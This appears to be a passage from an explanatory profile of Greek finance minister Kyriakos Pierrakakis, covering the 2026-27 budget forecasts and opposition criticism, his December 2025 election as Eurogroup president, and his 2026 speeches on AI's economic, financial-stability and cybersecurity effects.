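Unemployment is expected to average 8.4 per cent in 2026 and 7.9 per cent in 2027, which would be the lowest level since 2008. Inflation was 4 per cent in 2026 and should ease to 2.8 per cent.

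When critics called his new forecasts too optimistic, Pierrakakis answered that "we usually exceed even our own targets", Sofokleousin reported. Greece did beat its targets for the surplus and the debt, but growth and investment fell short. An energy shock that he could not have prevented explains part of the shortfall, but the shortfall still undermines the idea that his forecasts are usually too cautious.

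Much of the fall in the ratio of debt to GDP in 2026 came from inflation and growth. The ratio falls when GDP in current prices grows faster than the debt. If all prices had risen by the same 4 per cent as consumer prices, then with 2 per cent real growth the ratio would have dropped from 145.4 per cent in 2025 to about 137 per cent in 2026, even if the government had repaid no debt. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect, because imported energy raises consumer prices more than it raises GDP.

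Pierrakakis says 2026 will be the first year in twenty that Greece does not have the highest debt ratio in the EU. In October the Hellenic Fiscal Council, which independently checks the government's budgets, had said the ratio would remain the highest, according to Xinhua's *Greece projects 2.3 pct growth in 2027 budget draft* (2026). The Council was commenting on the draft budget, which put the 2026 ratio at 136.8 per cent, one point above the final version. Greece is likely to give up the highest ratio, but by a narrow margin, and the final statistics for 2026 will show whether it did.

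### The 2027 budget

The 2027 budget sets aside 2.2 billion euros for permanent income rises and tax cuts. Public employees will receive an extra 500 euros a year, social insurance contributions will fall, and VAT on period products and incontinence pads will drop from 24 to 13 per cent. The government also aims to raise the monthly minimum wage to 1,000 euros. Public investment will reach 11 billion euros, and small and medium-sized firms will get access to 1.5 billion euros in new financing. For the first time, the ministry submitted the budget only in digital form, with a QR code anyone can use to open it. Pierrakakis pointed this out in a statement that Fessa (2026) published in full in *Κρατικός Προϋπολογισμός 2027* ("State Budget 2027").

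The main dispute is over investment. Grants from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which paid for much of the recent building and equipment, have ended. The European Commission expects investment to grow by 2.5 per cent in 2027 and the economy by 1.5 per cent, while the government expects investment to grow by 7.9 per cent and the economy by 2.3 per cent. Pierrakakis answers that firms and public bodies have already signed contracts for projects worth 29.3 billion euros, financed by the recovery fund, the banks and the companies themselves.

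Money under a signed contract will probably be spent eventually, but Greek projects often run late, and the forecast depends on how much gets built in 2027. Investment also missed his forecast in 2026, when recovery grants were still available. The Fiscal Council takes a middle position. It endorsed the forecasts behind the draft budget as a basis for planning, but itself expected growth of 2 per cent in 2027.

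The same disagreement affects one of his favourite claims, that Greece is growing almost twice as fast as the eurozone. For 2027, he compares his ministry's forecast of 2.3 per cent growth for Greece with the Commission's forecast of 1.2 per cent for the eurozone. Using the Commission's forecasts for both, Greece would grow only about a quarter faster.

Longer-term forecasts have also become more favourable. In late 2025 Pierrakakis expected debt to be 119 per cent of GDP in 2029. A year later he announced that the government was upgrading all its forecasts up to 2030, when debt should be down to 110 per cent, Enikos reported.

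### Living costs, wages and housing

The opposition mainly complains that households have not benefited from the good budget figures. PASOK, his former party, cites OECD data for the first quarter of 2026, in which Greece had the largest quarterly fall in real household income per person of all the countries compared, according to Enikos. It also argues that high prices produce the surplus. VAT is a percentage of the price, so the state collects more when prices rise, and pay rises that only keep up with prices still bring in extra income tax. PASOK says that by October VAT revenue was 1.2 billion euros above target and personal income tax revenue was 560 million above it, Karamangali (2026) reported in *ΠΑΣΟΚ για Προσχέδιο Προϋπολογισμού 2027* ("PASOK on the Draft Budget 2027").

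This argument is strong because it uses his best result against him. It would be stronger if it fully explained where the extra revenue came from, since better tax collection and higher employment also raise revenue. Some of the money also goes back to households through subsidies and tax cuts.

Pierrakakis partly concedes the point. In an interview summarised by Newpost, he said people in a supermarket think about how much money they have left for the month, and are right to demand more from the government. He gave the example of a couple who each earn the average wage and have two children. Their net income rose from about 33,000 euros in 2019 to more than 44,500 in 2025, though he accepted that higher prices had absorbed part of the increase. His example ends before the inflation of 2026, so it does not contradict the OECD figure. It also leaves out pensioners, single parents and everyone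 who earns less than the average.

Pierrakakis rejects a general cut in VAT, which he says would cost several billion euros a year with no guarantee that shops would pass it on. He prefers direct payments and VAT cuts on a few products whose prices the state can monitor. He says the existing heating oil relief of about 40 cents a litre, including the refineries' contribution, is worth more than a cut in fuel duty would be. He has also repeated the government's promise to lower electricity costs by 30 per cent over the coming years through investment in infrastructure, though this will not reduce this winter's bills.

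Opponents and unions want the government to restore the extra monthly salaries and pensions that Greeks lost during the debt crisis. Pierrakakis replies that the government has taken 32 steps to raise public sector pay and benefits, at a permanent cost of 3.28 billion euros a year. He also points to the abolition of the "personal difference", a rule that had kept many older pensioners from receiving annual increases. He says he bases such decisions on the money available, not the electoral calendar. Sofokleousin reported from the committee debate on 26 November that the opposition regards the whole budget as a pre-election story.

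The argument over housing is partly about bad loans. Investment funds bought many of the mortgages that Greeks could no longer pay after the crisis, and borrowers can lose their homes at auction. Pierrakakis blames Alexis Tsipras, the SYRIZA prime minister from 2015 to 2019, for letting in the funds and introducing electronic auctions. He adds that the present government has raised fines on loan managers tenfold. This is a fair answer to Tsipras, but New Democracy has been responsible for the system since 2019. For tenants, his main measure is still the refund of one month's rent, about 8 per cent of the annual total. The refund adds no homes to the market, and where homes are scarce, landlords may be able to recover some of it by raising the rent.

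## How did he come to lead the Eurogroup, and what has he said there about AI?

The Eurogroup exists because the euro countries share a currency but set their own budgets. Under Protocol 14 to the EU treaties, their finance ministers meet informally with the European Commission and, by invitation, the European Central Bank (ECB). The Eurogroup cannot pass laws. Ecofin, the council of finance ministers from all EU countries, makes the binding decisions and often meets the next day. By then the euro ministers have usually agreed on a position, which gives the Eurogroup a good deal of influence even though it is informal.

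The Eurogroup's president chairs the meetings, draws up the agenda and the work programme, and speaks for the group afterwards. He cannot overrule a minister or commit any country's money. His main power is over what the ministers spend their time on. The job is part-time, and Pierrakakis also runs the Greek finance ministry.

On the day the ministers elected him Eurogroup president, they also elected him chairman of the Board of Governors of the European Stability Mechanism, the euro countries' rescue fund (Gramegna, 2025, *Remarks by Managing Director Pierre Gramegna*). The fund is one of Greece's largest creditors, which gives a Greek minister in this post a conflict of interest. The conflict is limited because the governors decide on loans by mutual agreement and the chairman cannot change the terms alone.

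### The election of December 2025

The presidency fell vacant early. Paschal Donohoe, the Irish minister who had held it since 2020, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving for the World Bank. The call for candidates opened on 24 November and closed four days later, according to the Council of the EU's *Election of the Eurogroup President*. Any sitting member of the Eurogroup could stand, and the winner needed a simple majority, which meant 11 of the 20 ministers. (Bulgaria became the 21st euro country three weeks after the vote.)

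Pierrakakis's only opponent for the Eurogroup presidency was Vincent Van Peteghem, Belgium's budget minister and a former finance minister. Both belong to the centre-right European People's Party, so the other ministers had little reason to prefer either of them on party grounds.

Van Peteghem ran at a bad time for a Belgian candidate. The EU was debating whether to use the Russian central bank's frozen assets to finance a large loan to Ukraine. Most of those assets are held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, and the Belgian government feared enormous claims against Belgium if Russia sued and won. Many other governments wanted to go ahead. Before the vote, Van Peteghem told the news agency ANP that Belgium's position might "cost him points", but insisted that Belgium would not change it in return for the presidency, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgian Budget minister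 loses Eurogroup president election*. A week after the vote, EU leaders set the plan aside and agreed to borrow the money jointly.

On 11 December, the ministers began with an indicative vote, a test of support before the formal decision. Van Peteghem saw that he could not win and withdrew, which left Pierrakakis as the only candidate. This could explain why Protothema's *Kyriakos Pierrakakis unanimously elected President of the Eurogroup* (2025) describes a unanimous election, while Belga News Agency gives Van Peteghem five votes. If every minister backed one of the two in the indicative vote, Pierrakakis had 15 votes.

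Agence Europe's *Twelve years after sovereign debt crisis, Greece's Kyriakos Pierrakakis to preside* (2025) also reported a clear first-round result in his favour. The exact numbers are less certain because the official announcement gave no tally. The account of the withdrawal comes from a Greek government official, quoted by Euractiv, who had an obvious interest in a decisive win.

### Why he won

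In 2015 the other Eurogroup ministers told Greece what it had to do to get another loan and stay in the euro. Ten years later the group elected Pierrakakis, a Greek minister, as its president. Valdis Dombrovskis, the European commissioner for the economy, recalled that people had once questioned Greece's membership of the euro, and called the election "an important symbolic moment". António Costa, president of the European Council, described it as recognition of how far Greece had come in ten years.

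The Eurogroup had already had presidents from two other countries that had needed rescue loans: Donohoe from Ireland and his predecessor, Mário Centeno, from Portugal. Greece, however, was the hardest case.

Protothema attributed the result to Greece's recovery, alliances within the European People's Party and Pierrakakis's growing influence, and said Belgium's stance on the Russian assets had affected the vote. His influence is the hardest of these factors to judge. Makis Keravnos, the Cypriot minister who chaired the meeting, said colleagues had "highly valued" Pierrakakis's contributions, but he praised both candidates in the same remarks. Pierrakakis had also been attending the Eurogroup for only nine months.

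Belgium had a second, less noticed problem. At the same meeting, the Eurogroup asked Belgium and Spain to submit the draft budget plans they still owed (Keravnos, 2025, *Remarks by Makis Keravnos, acting President of the Eurogroup*). This was awkward for Belgium's budget minister, who wanted to lead the group, especially against a rival whose country had a large surplus.

The ministers did not explain their votes, so any ranking of the reasons is partly guesswork. Greece's budget results probably made Pierrakakis acceptable to governments that care about fiscal discipline, and Belgium's isolation probably made the contest easier for him.

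### The presidency so far

Pierrakakis drew two lessons from his election, according to Agence Europe. He thought the old division between "frugal" northern countries and southern "spenders" had subsided, because they all now faced similar problems, such as Russia's war in Ukraine and technological change. He also thought Europe already knew what to do from two 2024 reports, Mario Draghi's on competitiveness and Enrico Letta's on the single market, and should now concentrate on "delivery".

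By that standard, his first year has been modest, though the Eurogroup cannot legislate and was never likely to deliver much by itself. The ministers' clearest decision came in January, when they chose Boris Vujčić, the governor of Croatia's central bank, as the candidate to succeed ECB vice-president Luis de Guindos, who was due to leave at the end of May 2026. The European Council formally appoints the vice-president, but the finance ministers select the candidate at the Eurogroup. Pierrakakis oversaw the selection, which had opened the day before he took office.

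In *Remarks by Kyriakos Pierrakakis following the Eurogroup meeting of 9 July 2026*, Pierrakakis (2026) described two more decisions the ministers made that day. They adopted a common statement on digital finance after several months of work. It calls for clearer law, support for new digital financial products and better preparation for the risks. It is a political text and does not change any law.

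They also approved a work programme for the next twelve months, with four priorities:

- coordinating national budgets;
- the savings and investment union, a plan to help savings flow across borders into European companies;
- competitiveness and economic security;
- strengthening the euro as an international, digital and strategic currency.

On energy, he has mainly issued warnings. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil and gas reaches the world market, was the main concern in the spring. In early May he said governments must prepare for the most difficult scenarios, and Protothema's *We must be prepared for the toughest economic scenarios* (2026) reported warnings of an energy shock, stagflation (rising prices in a stagnant economy) and limited room in national budgets. A month later, in *Competitiveness, Investment and Resilience* (Pierrakakis, 2026),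 he told an audience in Paris that the crisis had been an acute focus of most recent Eurogroup meetings. The Eurogroup has no budget, so any relief for households and firms had to come from national governments or other EU bodies. When the ministers met in Dublin on 18 September, he was still calling for faster reform and vigilance against immediate risks, according to iefimerida.gr's *Πιερρακάκης από Eurogroup* (2026).

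He holds that countries must strengthen their armed forces without abandoning the fiscal rules they agreed in 2024. In July he promised that the Eurogroup would discuss defence financing more systematically, but he announced no new money.

Progress on capital markets depends on legislation still under negotiation. At the Economist conference in Athens on 8 July, Pierrakakis said the ministers had already discussed a package on market integration and supervision at both the Eurogroup and Ecofin. To Vima quoted him as saying that the remaining question was "until when, how fast and in what best way".

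The digital euro would be electronic cash, issued by the ECB, for everyday payments. Pierrakakis wants it in use by 2029, according to Cyprus Mail's *Eurogroup chief backs digital euro rollout by 2029* (2026). Informat.ro's *Kyriakos Pierrakakis warns that Europe cannot afford self absorption* (2026) summarises his speech to the European Investment Bank's 2026 forum, where he described a law in 2026, a pilot in 2027 and a system ready for possible launch around 2029. On 9 July he welcomed a favourable vote in the European Parliament. The Eurogroup can press for this timetable, but Parliament and the Council of the EU write the law and the ECB decides on the launch.

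### If he leaves the Greek government

His Eurogroup term runs until June 2028, and the ministers can renew it. Greece must hold a general election by the summer of 2027, about a year before that term ends. In July 2026 Pierrakakis said the election would take place at the end of the four-year parliamentary term, iefimerida reported.

Losing the finance ministry would not automatically end his presidency. Protocol 14 sets the length of the president's term and who elects the president, but has no rule for a president who leaves national office. Jeroen Dijsselbloem of the Netherlands stopped being finance minister in October 2017 and stayed on as president until his term ended the following January. Donohoe kept the post when he moved to a different Irish ministry in December 2022. Neither case closely matches that of a president who leaves government with a year left to serve. The other ministers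 would have to decide whether to keep a president who was no longer a finance minister.

### AI on the Eurogroup's agenda

Pierrakakis wanted finance ministers to take up AI, which they had not traditionally treated as their subject. News.gr's *Πιερρακάκης στο POLITICO* (2026) ("Pierrakakis in Politico") summarised his interview with Politico on 2 July. He said the ministers would discuss AI and cybersecurity the following week, and he intended to propose a separate Eurogroup workstream on AI, innovation and technological sovereignty. He argued that Europe has limited money and needs a coherent strategy for its technological choices. He wanted it to stop exporting its best ideas and then importing the value they create, but without copying Silicon Valley or trying to be self-sufficient in everything.

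At the Economist conference on 8 July, he asked for a common European doctrine on AI so that Europe would not trail the United States and China. He added that one continent was not enough to regulate AI models, according to Kouneli (2026), in *Πιερρακάκης από Economist* ("Pierrakakis at the Economist"). He also repeated a more concrete proposal, a common European auction of 5G and 6G spectrum to help finance technology. This would be hard to achieve because the proceeds now go to national treasuries, and his colleagues would have to give up some control over them.

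The Eurogroup's discussion took place the next day, with Arthur Mensch, the founder and chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, as guest. Mensch knows the subject well, but Mistral would benefit if governments steered more capital towards European AI firms, as Pierrakakis wants. Afterwards Pierrakakis said AI could help financial firms manage risk and resist cyberattacks, but that attackers could use the same capabilities and put the whole financial system at risk. He noted that two European watchdogs, the European Systemic Risk Board and the Single Supervisory Mechanism (through which the ECB supervises large banks), had stressed the dangers of the most advanced AI models that same week.

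He reported no decision on AI from that meeting. The four priorities of the new work programme did not include the separate workstream he had promised a week earlier, although he said the ministers would discuss technological sovereignty more systematically. The Eurogroup has discussed AI under his presidency, but there is no sign that it has adopted any AI measures.

### Governments, auditors and the Greek state

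On 1 October he discussed AI with Thomas Friedman, a columnist for The New York Times, at the Athens Democracy Forum. "Change is exponential, but our perception is linear," he said, according to Skai.gr. He argued that no state is big enough to manage AI alone, and that Europe must take part in making decisions and cannot limit itself to regulating. Pierrakakis, a finance minister with a computer science degree, also said that policymaking could no longer be left to economists and lawyers, because it also needs people who understand technology.

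He was more specific about cybersecurity. AI can find weaknesses in computer systems at unprecedented speed and scale, while governments still run on old digital infrastructure. One proposed answer is to use AI to defend against AI, which he said must come with strong rules. He also called for a global governance framework, but did not explain which countries would join or what it would require of them. Lykavitos.gr quoted him as saying that the question is how to both limit the risks and release AI's potential.

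In remarks on internal auditing, which Cretalive reported on 12 November, Pierrakakis said AI strengthens auditing but also needs to be audited. The Greek word *elenchos* means both "audit" and "control", so he can also be read as saying that AI needs to be kept under control. His 2022 law had already applied a similar idea to public bodies.

At the fifth GenAI Summit SE Europe, he said Greece can play a leading part in AI, the newspaper Makedonia reported on 17 November. According to Newpost, he presented a fully digital state as the foundation for this, called for a common European technology strategy and warned about the cost of cybersecurity.

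The connection makes some sense because AI tools for hospitals or schools work better when the state's records are digital and its systems can exchange them, a point he had made in Athens in October. But this gives Greece an advantage only in using AI in public services. Companies that develop leading models need computing power, capital and researchers, which good government websites don't provide. He was also relying on his own record at the digital ministry, where he left the work on the state's data unfinished.

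### The London speech

Pierrakakis gave his fullest account of AI in a speech at London Business School, which the Eurogroup released on 1 December. He compared AI to "the race to the moon" and a "democratised nuclear arms race", according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* (2026). He used the second phrase to mean that powerful capabilities could reach companies and "potentially malicious individuals" as well as states. This is a concern about misuse by people, not a view on whether AI itself could escape human control.

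Most of the speech was about economics. He described AI as three shocks that arrive together but may play out at different speeds.

The first is an investment shock. Companies must pay for data centres, advanced chips and electricity networks before most of the gains arrive. Governments and large technology firms increasingly compete for the same capital, energy and skilled workers, when borrowing is no longer cheap. Competition for capital can raise the interest that governments pay, which matters a great deal to a country with as much debt as Greece.

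Pierrakakis said the economic benefits of AI could lag behind the technology, because giving employees AI tools is not the same as reorganising a company around them. AI could narrow Europe's productivity gap with the United States or widen it.

The third shock is about who gains and who loses. He expects AI to affect highly skilled work as well as routine tasks, and to cause a "mass transition" between jobs rather than mass unemployment. Schools and universities would have to prepare people to retrain several times over a longer working life. His forecast depends on new jobs appearing about as quickly as old ones disappear. His own warning about different speeds gives reason to doubt this, because jobs could disappear long before the new investment creates others.

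He also saw two dangers in finance. The first is that shares linked to AI may be overpriced even if the technology proves as valuable as its supporters expect, and he compared the present with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The second is that banks and funds may rely on similar models and data. Each might make better decisions on its own, but they could all react alike at once, for example by selling the same assets, making the system "collectively more fragile".

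His main request was that finance ministries and central banks build AI into their economic scenarios, budget forecasts and assessments of financial stability, bankingnews.gr reported. He also called for an explicit strategy for AI adoption across the European economy. Reports of his 2026 speeches mention no specific law, new regulator or limit on AI developers. The forecasting proposal is practical and would take fewer resources than those measures, and he could start with the Greek finance ministry's medium-term plans without the Eurogroup's agreement.
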